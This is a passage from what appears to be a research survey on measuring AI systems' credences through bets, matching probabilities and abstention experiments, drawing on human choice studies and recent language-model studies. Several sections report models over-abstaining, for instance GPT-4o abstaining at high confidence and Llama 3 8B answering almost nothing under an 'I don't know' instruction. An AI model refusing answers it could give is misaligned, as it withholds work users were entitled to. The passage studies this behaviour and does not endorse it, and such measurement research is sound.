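The effect of a very small bonus is hard to detect in noisy answers. In the logistic model from the first section, with a ticket that pays 1 and α = 20, a bonus of 0.02 raises an indifferent system's choice probability from 50% to only 60%, while a bonus of 0.20 raises it to 98%. The larger bonus is a better test if it is still too small to settle the choice for a system with a wide range.

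#### A credence below the payoff threshold

Experimenters often reward abstaining. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses 1 and abstaining earns 0.4. If a model's credence in its answer is c, answering has an expected payoff of c − (1 − c) = 2c − 1, which exceeds 0.4 only if c is above 0.7. A model with a credence of 0.65 should abstain, even though it assigns its answer a better than even chance of being right.

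If the observer lowers the payment for abstaining to 0.2, the threshold falls to 0.6 and this model should answer. However, a cautious model whose credence ranges from 0.62 to 0.80 would also abstain at the higher payment and answer at the lower one. To tell the two apart, the observer can offer each model a ticket that pays 1 if its answer is wrong, at a price of 0.30. The model with the precise credence of 0.65 values the ticket at 0.35 and will buy it. The cautious model may value it at only 0.20, in which case it will decline.

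#### Reluctance to act

A system may require a minimum expected gain, k, before it does anything. This has the same effect as being paid k to abstain. If k = 10 and the system has a credence of 0.6 that a ticket will pay 100, it refuses to buy or sell the ticket at any price between 50 and 70, as would a system with no minimum gain and a credence range of 0.5–0.7.

Raising the stakes distinguishes a reluctant system from one with imprecise credences. For a ticket that pays S, the reluctant system declines prices from cS − k to cS + k, a band that covers 2k/S of the payoff. If the ticket pays 1,000, the reluctant system declines only prices between 590 and 610, while a system with a credence range of 0.5–0.7 declines prices between 500 and 700.

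Risk aversion has the opposite effect. For the earlier square-root agent with a credence of 0.6 and wealth of 10,000, the refusal band is about 0.599–0.601 of the payoff when the ticket pays 100 and widens to about 0.57–0.63 when it pays 5,000.

#### Loss aversion

Suppose a system has a credence of 0.6 in E and counts losses double. If it buys a ticket at price p that pays 1 if E happens and nothing otherwise, it gains 1 − p if E happens and loses p if it doesn't. It therefore buys only if 0.6(1 − p) is greater than 2 × 0.4p, which requires p to be below about 0.43. Similarly, it sells only above 0.75. Multiplying every gain and loss by ten doesn't change which bets it accepts, so varying the stakes can't distinguish this system from one with an imprecise credence of 0.43–0.75.

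Matching probabilities can distinguish loss aversion from ambiguity aversion, because neither the bet on E nor the bet on a known chance can lose money. A loss-averse system with a credence of 0.6 in E matches E to a chance of 0.6 and not-E to 0.4, which add up to 1. An ambiguity-averse system that goes by the worst case in its range of 0.43–0.75 matches them to 0.43 and 0.25, which add up to 0.68. A sum of 1 doesn't prove that beliefs are precise, though, since a system that values each bet at the midpoint of its range also has matching probabilities that add up to 1.

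#### A habit of declining

If a system declines out of habit, the payoffs hardly affect its choice. To test for this, the observer can offer it a ticket that pays 100 whatever happens, at a price of 10. No credence or range of credences justifies refusing that offer. The observer can also reword an offer without changing its payoffs. A system that weighs the payoffs should answer as before, whereas a habit may depend on a particular phrase.

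The table shows what each explanation predicts. In the last column, the system must choose between the ticket and the known chance.

| Explanation | Prices declined, ticket paying 100 | Prices declined, ticket paying 1,000 | Ticket on a fair coin, paying 100, offered at 45 | Matching probabilities for E and not-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of 0.5–0.7, going by the worst case | 50–70 | 500–700 | Buys | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 |
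| Indifference at a credence of 0.6 | 60 only | 600 only | Buys | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 |
| Credence of 0.6, and declining pays 10 | 50–70 | 590–610 | Declines | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 |
| Credence of 0.6, and reluctance of 10 | 50–70 | 590–610 | Declines | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 |
| Credence of 0.6, and losses count double | 43–75 | 430–750 | Declines | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 |
| Credence of 0.6, and a habit of declining | Every price | Every price | Declines | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 |

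A system may refuse a bet because it is paid to decline or because it is reluctant to bet. The refusals look the same, so the observer has to remove the payment and see whether they continue. The most useful single control is a bet on a fair coin. If the system trades readily on the coin but not on E, it probably lacks a precise belief about E, unless it was indifferent at the price offered.

### People who may say they don't know

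Economists have run experiments that let people report that they can't rank two gambles. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked 639 people online to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day, three days later, would be a verb. One gamble paid $2 if it was a verb and $14 if it was not. Each person compared 25 gambles with each of two reference gambles. They could rank either gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or say that they didn't know.

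It is hard to reward people for honestly saying that they don't know. If the experimenter picks a gamble at random whenever someone gives that answer, people who like randomising will give it too. Nielsen and Rigotti instead told people that an algorithm would learn from their rankings, ignore the comparisons they couldn't make, and choose between two other gambles on their behalf.

In this experiment, 39% of people said at least once that they didn't know, but people gave that answer in only about 3% of all comparisons and reported a tie in about 4.5%. If people use the four answers as intended, the answers directly separate indifference from indecision.

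Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that the indecision came mainly from people being unsure how much risk they wanted to take, rather than from imprecise beliefs. Of the people who were unsure of their probability for a verb, 43% reported at least one comparison they couldn't make, compared with 36% of those who were sure of it. When Nielsen and Rigotti ran the experiment again with a known probability of one third or one half, the same share of people still said they didn't know. An AI system that can't rank two gambles on E might also be unsure how much risk to take, so the observer should give it the same gambles with known chances before drawing any conclusion about its credence in E.

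#### Forcing a choice

The same people also made all the comparisons without being able to report a tie or say they didn't know. Violations of transitivity, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, were far more common when they had to choose. Ties and indecision explained about a third of these violations. Forcing a system to choose may therefore create some of the incoherence that an observer records.

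Nielsen and Rigotti also found that 95% of people reversed themselves at least once, ranking one gamble strictly higher in one part of the experiment and choosing the other gamble in the other part. They interpret these reversals as unreported indecision. But a 6% chance of a slip in each of 50 comparisons would also produce at least one reversal in about 95% of people, so the figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Better evidence for their interpretation is that reversals were most common in the comparisons that other people most often said they couldn't make.

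*Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) reviews experiments from 2022 and 2025 in which some people could defer a choice and others could not. People who had to choose were less consistent. But deferring can also reflect unstable preferences, a wish to keep options open or the effort of working out which option is better, so this difference doesn't prove that the people who had to choose were undecided.

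#### Separating indecision from hedging

Halevy and his coauthors designed an experiment in which choices depend only on belief. They showed 218 students pairs of shapes and offered a prize of 30 Canadian dollars for a correct bet on which was larger. Everyone wants to bet on the larger shape, so a person who finds the choice hard must be unsure which one that is. The students could not lose money on the bets, which rules out loss aversion as an explanation.

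For each shape, the students reported the known chance of winning that they considered as good as a bet on that shape. They could give a single number or an interval. If the wheel's chance fell inside the interval, they received either the bet or the wheel, with equal probability. They also chose between the two bets and could mix them in any proportion.

A person may mix bets to hedge. An even mix of the two bets, like the coin toss between f and g in the previous section, has a known chance of winning, one half. Someone who dislikes unknown chances but can rank every option may prefer this mix to either bet.

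Hedging can explain only some intervals. If a person reports 0.45–0.55 for both shapes and can rank every option, the upper end of 0.55 implies that an even mix of the left bet and a 0.55 wheel is at least as good to them as the wheel alone. The same holds for the right bet. Someone who likes hedging should then also find an even mix of those two mixtures at least as good as the wheel. But this larger mix is half wheel and half an even mix of the two bets, so its chance of winning is 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.525, and anyone who wants to win would rather have the wheel's 0.55. A person who reports these intervals therefore either can't rank some of the options or violates a very weak consistency condition.

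The students' choices fitted a single credence in 53% of rounds. They were certain in 31% and gave each shape exactly one half in 21%. They reported at least one interval in 41% of rounds, and 43% of those rounds failed tests like the one above. These failures make up about one sixth of all rounds, which Halevy and colleagues treat as a conservative estimate of how often the students couldn't rank the options.

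The maximin rule predicts two single numbers that add up to less than 1, but the students gave such numbers and then chose consistently with maximin in only 0.5% of rounds. An observer who looks only for low sums could therefore miss a lot of imprecise belief.

#### Choosing everything on the menu

An observer can also measure indifference by letting people choose several options at once. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, offered 138 people 50 menus of gift-card pairs, each pair worth £20. Anyone who chose everything on a menu received one of its options at random. Anyone who chose only some of the options could make a final choice later, but lost money if they switched to an option they had left out. Choosing everything is therefore safe only for someone who is indifferent, because anyone with a favourite might receive something worse.

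In this experiment, 71% of people chose every option on a menu at least once, and they chose both options on 16% of the two-option menus. The design separates indifference from strict preference but not from indecision, since a person who can't compare two gift cards may also select both. Adding £1 to one of the cards would apply the small-improvement test.

### Confidence and abstention in language models

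If a language model abstains because its credence is below a threshold, its confidence should predict when it abstains. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four models from 2024 and 2025. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 factual questions, each with four options and no option to abstain. The researchers measured its confidence as the probability it gave its chosen option, rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions. They then asked the same questions with abstention as a fifth option.

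GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted these abstentions about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or wording did. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. If a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1, an agent with this threshold would act as if abstaining earned 0.54.

But the prompt specified no payoffs. It contained a false warning that some questions might have no correct option, along with the advice that "it's better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o's apparent reluctance may therefore come from the prompt rather than from a stable trait.

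#### Changing confidence from inside

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence causes abstention by altering the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They first measured how its activity differed between questions where it strongly favoured an answer over abstaining and questions where it favoured one only slightly. On new questions, the model abstained 28.2% of the time without any change, 7.0% when they added this difference to its activity, and 66.5% when they subtracted it.

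They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision. This split is less informative than the overall effect because their measure of confidence subtracts the probability the model gives to abstaining, so it partly measures the decision it is supposed to explain. The intervention clearly controls abstention, but it might do so partly by making abstaining more attractive.

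#### Stating a threshold

Kumaran and colleagues also told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given percentage. GPT-4o abstained more as the percentage rose, which pure habit would not explain. But it was still overcautious. When told to abstain only below 46% confidence, it abstained about half the time at 80% confidence.

With the same prompt, Gemma 3 27B abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. A model's response to a threshold can therefore depend heavily on the prompt's wording.

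### Payoffs that a model may ignore

Experimenters can tell a model when to abstain, or they can state the payoffs and leave the model to work out the threshold. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told the model the payoffs used above: +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining. They also asked the model how confident it was and included principles about truthfulness and evidence in the prompt. After each abstention, they required the model to give its best guess.

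GPT-5 mini answered 56% of a set of questions about mostly obscure facts. When it was forced to guess after abstaining, its confidence peaked near 0.3, well below the threshold of 0.7. We would expect this from a model that abstains because its credence is low. The forced guesses also distinguish this explanation from indiscriminate refusal, which would withhold right and wrong answers equally often.

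More extreme payoffs, however, had much less effect than they should have. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 raises the threshold for answering from 0.7 to above 0.99, but GPT-5 mini withheld about the same share of its wrong answers at both penalties (48.1% and 47.4%). When abstaining earned 40, the model should never have answered, since even a right answer earned only 1. It withheld more of its wrong answers, but still gave 67.7% of the answers it would get right. It was evidently not calculating expected payoffs from the numbers in the prompt.

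When Zong and colleagues stopped asking GPT-5 mini for its confidence but kept the payoffs the same, the share of questions it answered fell from 56% to 25%. With a simpler prompt that gave no payoffs and told models to say "I don't know" when uncertain, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 29% and Llama 3 8B only 0.2%. Llama's near-total refusal looks like a learned response to the instruction, because it answered 45% of the same questions when given the full set of payoffs and principles.

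#### One sentence against the threshold

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separates the effects of wording and payoffs. The experiment uses a scoring rule that Adam Kalai and coauthors proposed. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and abstaining earns t, so a model should answer only if its credence in its answer is above t. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on short factual questions.

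At t = 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that instruction, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase in t lowered the rate by 5.5 points, although the rule requires the rate to rise.

The flat rate under the added sentence could in principle reflect very low credences, because a model that thinks nearly all its answers are probably wrong should abstain at every threshold from 0.5 up. To test this, Moon estimated each answer's chance of being right from the model's own assessment of it, corrected using questions with known answers. If the models had answered whenever this estimate was above 0.5, they would have answered 46% of the questions and been right on 71% of those. The models had usable information about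 their own accuracy but made little use of it when deciding whether to abstain.

Low credence also can't explain why a model declines a question at one threshold and answers it at a higher one. Without the added sentence, the models did this on an average of 13.5% of questions, and on up to 40% for one version. Some of these reversals may be noise, and the stated threshold might change what a model believes about its answer.

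Another of Moon's tests did not require the model to form a credence. The prompt showed the model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means applying it perfectly, the models averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two had to judge their own answers, with the added sentence in the prompt, raising the threshold t from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only about 3 points.

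Moon also trained one of the small models, OLMo 3 7B, to abstain according to the stated threshold. At t = 0.75, the model answered 1% of the questions. When the prompt also asked for a reply of a few words, the model answered at least 93%. The payoffs were identical, so the training had mostly taught the model a habit that depended on the prompt's wording.

These results come from small models and may not apply to the strongest ones. In the study by Kalai and coauthors, four frontier models did abstain more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored worse than a model that always abstained.

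These abstention experiments can distinguish a low credence from a habit of abstaining. They can't distinguish a low credence from a wide range of credence, because none of them offers the model a bet against its own answer. The same limit applies to the task, described in a later section, in which a model may defer a medical decision. After a model abstains, an experimenter could separate the two explanations by offering it a ticket that pays if its best guess is wrong.

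### When the options include "equal" and "depends"

Some experiments offer models one answer for indifference and another for having no ranking. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, in the abstract. The models then chose between actions in 3,000 moral dilemmas where the values conflict. In some conditions, they could also answer "equal preference" or "depends".

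With these answers available, the models chose one of them in 48.2% to 100% of the abstract comparisons. Gemma 3 4B answered "equal preference" about 70% of the time, while Qwen3 8B mostly answered "depends". These answers probably don't show which models are indifferent and which are undecided. Whether privacy matters more than truthfulness depends on the case, and a model that gives the same answer to every question may just be repeating a phrase that its training favoured. The small-improvement test is hard to apply to abstract values, but an experimenter could apply it to the dilemmas by making one action slightly better.

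Allowing neutral answers in the abstract comparisons changed how well those comparisons predicted the choices in the dilemmas. Mahajan and colleagues ranked the values once from the comparisons and once from the dilemmas, leaving out the neutral answers, and correlated the two rankings. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when the model had to pick a value every time. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could give a neutral answer in the comparisons but still had to choose in the dilemmas. This suggests that many of the forced answers were close to arbitrary.

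When the models could give neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation between their stated values and their choices fell to around zero or below for many of them. They gave too few definite answers to produce a reliable ranking, so a low correlation in this condition is poor evidence that a model's choices contradict its stated values.

#### Models that never say they can't tell

A model that always gives a definite answer may have no basis for it. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave models a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles that person would prefer. Suppose the person ranks four items, from best to worst, as a, b, c, d. The bundle of a and d has both the best item and the worst, so the correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell whether the person prefers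 it to the bundle of b and c.

GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model OSS-120B hardly ever gave that answer. On almost every such pair, they chose the bundle with the best single item, even when that was its only item and the other bundle had 20. They rarely mentioned that this was an assumption. The questions concern someone else's preferences, so they don't show whether the models have complete preferences of their own. But a model that fills gaps this way could also give precise-looking answers to every question about a bet when its evidence supports no particular number.

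Other questions listed pairwise preferences and asked about a pair not on the list. A chain of listed preferences settled the answer in some questions but not in others. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B often said that the pair couldn't be ranked when such a chain existed, because they stopped searching too early. When Hosseini and colleagues offered "not enough information" as an explicit option, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised more of the unsettled pairs, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 also chose that option for pairs the list did settle. A model that answers "I can't tell" may therefore only have given up on a calculation. An observer can check for this by including questions whose answers follow from the prompt.

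## Putting the questions to a language model and estimating from noisy answers

Suppose an observer offers a language model both sides of a bet at a series of prices to estimate its range of credence. The answers will depend on the model's beliefs, but also on the order of the options, the wording of the prompt and chance. A careful protocol removes some of these other influences and measures others. The observer then uses a statistical model of choice to estimate the range from the answers.

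### The protocol

Some of the best evidence on what can go wrong comes from choices between investments. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave twelve models pairs of portfolios with different expected returns and standard deviations (a measure of how much a return varies). The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and they had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. These choices aren't bets on events, but there is no obvious reason why the same problems wouldn't affect bets.

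#### Fix the event and how it will be settled

The question "Will it rain tomorrow?" doesn't specify the place or the amount of rain. Suppose a model reads it as "any rain at all" in half its runs, with a credence of 0.8, and as "at least 1 mm" in the other half, with a credence of 0.4. It will then buy the ticket in about half its runs at every price between 0.4 and 0.8, and no single credence explains that pattern. "The Heathrow weather station will record at least 1 mm of rain on 3 March 2027" is much less ambiguous. The prompt should also state what the model receives in each case, including when it declines, and give the same evidence every time.

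#### Ask each question in a fresh conversation

A model that has just bought at 0.50 can see that answer when it is offered the next price. It might buy again to be consistent, or treat the first price as a hint about the true chance. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) include a tendency to repeat the previous action in their model of repeated games, because they could otherwise mistake repetition for a preference. Buchanan and Foster avoid the problem by putting every question in a separate session.

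Answers from separate sessions still depend on each other if the observer builds each question from the last answer. In *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, Cui and Yu (2025) told models how many of 10 coin flips had landed heads and asked how many heads to expect in 100. A program then simulated 10 new flips, using the predicted share of heads as the chance of heads, and asked again with the new count. If each answer were a random draw from the model's updated beliefs about the coin, the answers late in a long chain would be distributed according to the beliefs the model held before seeing any flips.

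GPT-4o mini instead behaved as if it repeated the observed share, so that 7 heads in 10 became 70 in 100. The number of heads in the simulated flips then drifts up or down by chance until it reaches 0 or 10, and stays there. The final answers look like a belief that a coin always lands the same way up, which Cui and Yu call a "false prior". They detected it by changing the starting number of heads, which changed the outcome for GPT-4o mini but not for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku or Llama 3.1 70B. Bisection also builds each question from earlier answers, which is another reason to follow it with a few questions at fixed prices.

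#### Swap the order and labels of the options

Buchanan and Foster tested for position bias by offering the same portfolio as both option A and option B. A model that ignores position should choose each letter half the time. Their reflexivity score is 1 for an even split and 0 if the model always picks the same letter. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.84, but GPT-4o scored 0.01 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.00. Replacing A and B with random tokens made no meaningful difference, which suggests position matters more than the letter.

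This bias is harmless when the options are identical, but it also affects choices between different options. The seven open models saw each pair of portfolios in both orders. No model picked the same position both times in any of the 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. Models did so in 14% of comparisons that traded return against risk, and in 42% of those where the model's estimated utilities for the two portfolios were equal. Position bias is therefore strongest near indifference, which is where an observer looks for a credence.

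Letting a model reason before it answers may not reduce its bias toward one position. In four small open models, reasoning increased the bias, and in one of them it moved the bias from the first option to the second. The bias also varied with the portfolios on offer, so the observer should ask every question with the options in both orders instead of measuring an average bias once and subtracting it.

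The number of options should also stay fixed. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others changed the odds between the original two, slightly in some models and greatly in others. An observer who adds an "abstain" option halfway through an experiment could therefore change the odds of buying versus declining.

#### Vary the wording

The same researchers asked the open models about the same portfolios in three wordings and estimated a risk-aversion parameter from each. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimates were 0.0091, 0.0002 and 0.0058. The first and third imply that the model prefers a portfolio with a return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20% to one with a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 35%. The second implies the opposite preference. The standard errors were 0.0004 or less, so asking the same wording more often would not have revealed that the estimate depends on the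 wording. An observer should therefore use several wordings and report how much the estimate varies between them.

The form of the answer should stay the same across wordings of a question, because asking for a price instead of a choice can reverse a ranking, as a later section explains.

#### Sample repeatedly at a recorded temperature

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each word or word fragment it might write next. Buchanan and Foster prove that ordinary sampling gives the same choice probabilities as adding a random number to each score and picking the highest total, with the spread of the random numbers proportional to the temperature. For a one-letter answer, halving the temperature therefore doubles the model's apparent sensitivity to the difference between two options. At a temperature of zero, the observer learns which option has the higher score but not by how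 much.

With open models, the observer can read the choice probability from the model's scores in a single run. With most other models, the observer has to estimate it from repeated answers. Buchanan and Foster generally used 20 to 50 answers per question. If the true probability is one half, an estimate from 20 answers has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

Some models give nearly the same answer every time even at a temperature of 1, as Cui and Yu found with GPT-4o mini. A hundred purchases in a row at 0.60 show only that a model's buying price is comfortably above 0.60, not that the model is certain of the event. If the model always buys at 0.60 and never buys at 0.65, more repeats at those prices won't help, and the observer needs to try prices in between.

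#### Log refusals and unreadable answers

Buchanan and Foster's completeness score is the share of answers that name one of the options. It was at least 0.96 for ten of the twelve models, but 0.90 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.76 for Llama 3.1 70B. Formatting can cause some invalid answers, such as when a model starts with an asterisk to make its letter bold. Buchanan and Foster left invalid answers out of their estimates and reported them separately. Counting them as declined bets could make a model seem to have imprecise beliefs just because of how it formats its answers.

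### What it means to pay a model

The prizes offered to a language model are usually hypothetical, but an experimenter could make them more real by letting the model exchange its winnings for something it can use later in the task, such as extra web searches. The experimenter could also offer an outcome that the model already seems to value. A developer could reward winning bets during training, but the training would change the behaviour that the bets were meant to measure.

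*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested a hypothetical version of that idea on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.6 Plus. Each model first chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies. Utilities fitted to some of these choices predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing.

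The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated texts from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three language models judged the work without seeing the promised outcome.

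Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner (95% confidence interval 48.7–53.6%). It had no reliable advantage in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Promising a preferred outcome also didn't produce better work than promising nothing.

The models were capable of better work, since their texts won 76.8% of comparisons when the prompt urged them to perform well, with a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. Part of this gain may reflect length, because the models wrote longer texts when urged in three of the four tasks, and the judges tended to prefer longer ones. The promised outcomes also had some influence. Work that would fund something harmful won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no promised outcome.

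Bets can still be used to measure credences despite this result. A matching probability requires only that the model picks a higher chance of the prize over a lower one, and Zhou and Ackerman's fitted utilities show that hypothetical choices can be very orderly. But an observer shouldn't expect a more attractive prize to make a model think harder about the event. Asking it to think carefully is more promising, although the experiment measured writing quality, not the accuracy of credences.

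Abels and colleagues found a similar gap between tests and behaviour. They estimated language models' preferences from 15 standard tests of concern for oneself, other people, equality and the environment. These estimates didn't consistently predict what the language models did in three games about shared resources, whereas behavioural models fitted to one game predicted choices in the others somewhat. If the same is true of credences, this is another reason to prefer bets that resemble real decisions.

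### Separating noise from a range

The logit model described earlier gives a simple way to estimate credences from inconsistent answers. If a system buys a ticket with probability P at price p, its log-odds of buying are log(P / (1 − P)). For a system with credence c and sensitivity α, the model says that

log(P / (1 − P)) = α(c − p).

The log-odds of buying fall in a straight line as the price p rises. The steepness of the line is α, and the price at which the system buys half the time is c. To allow for a range of probabilities, the observer fits one line for buying, α(L − p), and another for selling, α(p − U), where L and U are the lower and upper probabilities.

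The table gives the answers we would expect from two imaginary systems. The first has credences ranging from 0.5 to 0.7 and an α of 20. The second has a single credence of 0.6 but is much noisier, with an α of 5.

| Price | Range: buys | Range: sells | Noisy credence: buys | Noisy credence: sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 98% | 0% | 82% | 18% |
| 0.4 | 88% | 0% | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2% | 62% | 38% |
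| 0.6 | 12% | 12% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 2% | 50% | 38% | 62% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 88% | 27% | 73% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 98% | 18% | 82% |

The first system's log-odds of buying are log(88/12), or about 2, at a price of 0.4 and about −2 at 0.6. The line falls by 4 as the price rises by 0.2, so α is 20, and it crosses zero at 0.5. The same calculation for selling gives a crossing at 0.7. With real answers, the points won't lie exactly on a line, so software finds the values of L, U and α that make the observed answers most likely.

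Noise flattens the second system's curves, but both still cross 50% at 0.6. The observer can also check for a range without fitting a curve, by adding the buying and selling percentages at each price. The sum is 100 at every price if the system has a single credence, however noisy its answers are, and less than 100 if it has a range. At 0.6, the first system's sum is 24. If the observer asks 100 times at each price on each side, the standard error of the gap between the crossings is about 0.01 for the first system and 0.024 for the second, so a gap of 0.2 would be easy to detect in either system.

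Loss aversion and the other causes of a price gap also separate the crossings, so the observer still needs the controls from the previous section. Mistakes in the protocol can separate them too. Suppose the second system has a position bias that adds 1 to the log-odds of whichever option comes first. If "decline" always comes first, its buying curve crosses 50% at 0.4 and its selling curve at 0.8, so it seems to have a wide range of credences. If "accept" always comes first, it seems willing to buy at up to 0.8 and sell at as little as 0.4, which would expose it to a sure loss. Averaging the log-odds from the two orders cancels the bias and puts both crossings back at 0.6.

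Invalid answers are nearly as harmful. If 24% of the second system's answers are unreadable, as with Llama 3.1 70B, and a program records them as declined bets, the crossings move to about 0.47 and 0.73. They move by the same amount if the system itself declines 24% of offers regardless of price. Abels and colleagues use a separate parameter to account for such lapses, which are choices unrelated to the value of the options. An observer can detect lapses by offering the ticket at 0.01. If the system buys only 76% of the time at that price, a credence near 0.6 can't explain it.

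### When beliefs and utilities trade off

The crossings are easy to interpret because a ticket has only two payoffs. Helzner studies the general case, in which an option can lead to several consequences whose utilities the observer doesn't know. The log-odds of choosing one option over another are then α times the difference in their expected utilities. The observer can infer only this product from the choices, since an α of 20 with a difference of 0.1 gives the same choice probabilities as an α of 10 with a difference of 0.2. Helzner removes this ambiguity by giving the worst consequence a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. On this scale, the choice probabilities determine α if the expected utilities are known and differ between options in at least one menu.

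Different combinations of beliefs and utilities can still explain the same choices about equally well, as with the two farmers, so Helzner's estimates of both stayed vague. A standard calibration check didn't reveal this because it examines one parameter at a time, and each one passed.

As the first section noted, adding lotteries with known chances barely narrowed the estimates of utility. Helzner also found no sign that they improve the estimate of α more than other choices do. In 100 simulated experiments, going from 25 to 50 choices under uncertainty reduced the error in α by 27%, and using known lotteries for the second 25 choices didn't detectably reduce it more than that. But the lotteries in this test weren't designed to measure utility efficiently. For future work, Helzner suggests comparing a middling consequence for certain with an even chance of the best and the worst, which is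 how Ramsey proposed to build a utility scale.

#### A demonstration on two models from 2024

Helzner also applied the method to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At each of five temperatures, the models made about 300 choices of which insurance claims to investigate and which urns to bet on. A higher temperature should make choices more random and therefore reduce α. The table shows the estimated change in α per one-unit rise in temperature, with 90% credible intervals.

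| Model | Insurance claims | Urns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −24.6 (−52.4 to −6.7) | −38.4 (−72.1 to −10.0) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −2.9 (−42.9 to 30.8) | −15.0 (−52.2 to 19.6) |

The method found an effect of temperature in two of the four cases, both with GPT-4o, but this doesn't show that temperature affects GPT-4o and Claude differently. In the insurance task, the experiment could reliably detect an effect on Claude only of at least 36 per unit of temperature, so it would probably have missed one as large as GPT-4o's. Both models are now old, so the experiment is more useful as a test of the method than as evidence about current systems.

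α measures more than the randomness of sampling. In the urn task, GPT-4o's α was about 110 at a temperature of zero, where sampling adds almost no randomness and α should be enormous. It was probably lower because the fitted expected utilities don't match the model's actual ranking of the options, and the method counts every mismatch as insensitivity. To measure the noise in a model's answers, an observer should repeat the same question rather than rely on how well a formula fits the answers to many different ones.

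The demonstration also couldn't recover the models' beliefs. Each task had 30 claims or urns, which gave at most 29 independent differences in expected utility, but the formula for beliefs had 64 free parameters in one task and 96 in the other. Most of these would stay undetermined however many times the questions were repeated. The method couldn't detect ambiguity aversion either. If a model avoids urns with unknown contents, its choices can be fitted equally well by assuming it is pessimistic about those urns, and some of them may count as noise.

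### A design for a single event

An observer who wants a single credence can avoid most of this trouble by using matching probabilities. The log-odds of choosing the bet on E over a known chance r are α(c − r), so under the assumptions given earlier, the two options are equally likely to be chosen when r = c, whatever the value of α. Finding a range still requires buying and selling prices.

The observer should also choose prices carefully because, as Buchanan and Foster point out, an answer is most informative near indifference. For the system with an α of 20, a question 0.2 away from the crossing gives only 7% as much information about the crossing's location as a question at the crossing. Buchanan and Foster recommend a broad first round, then a second round concentrated near the estimated point of indifference.

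For one event, the first round could use nine prices from 0.1 to 0.9, for buying and for selling, with both orders of the options, three wordings and two answers to each version. That takes 216 queries. The second round could use three prices 0.05 apart around each crossing, with the same orders and wordings and ten answers to each version, which takes another 360. The second round alone locates each crossing with a standard error of about 0.008 if α is 20 and about 0.03 if α is 5. These standard errors leave out any differences between wordings, and three wordings are enough to detect such differences but not to measure them well. The fair-coin control would take another 576 queries.

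## Checking that stated probabilities agree with choices

The design at the end of the last section, including its control, uses more than a thousand queries to find one range. A language model can state a probability in a single reply, and an observer could use that number instead if it agreed with the model's choices. Stated probabilities can agree with choices even when they are inaccurate. Every model in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* was overconfident about whether it would succeed at a task, but a model that acts on its inflated probabilities is still consistent.

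### Two tests without a utility function

Yamin and colleagues check for agreement without assuming a utility function for the model. They describe a patient and ask the model for the probability of a condition in one conversation and for a decision in another. The model can diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The researchers know whether the patient has the condition but don't tell the model.

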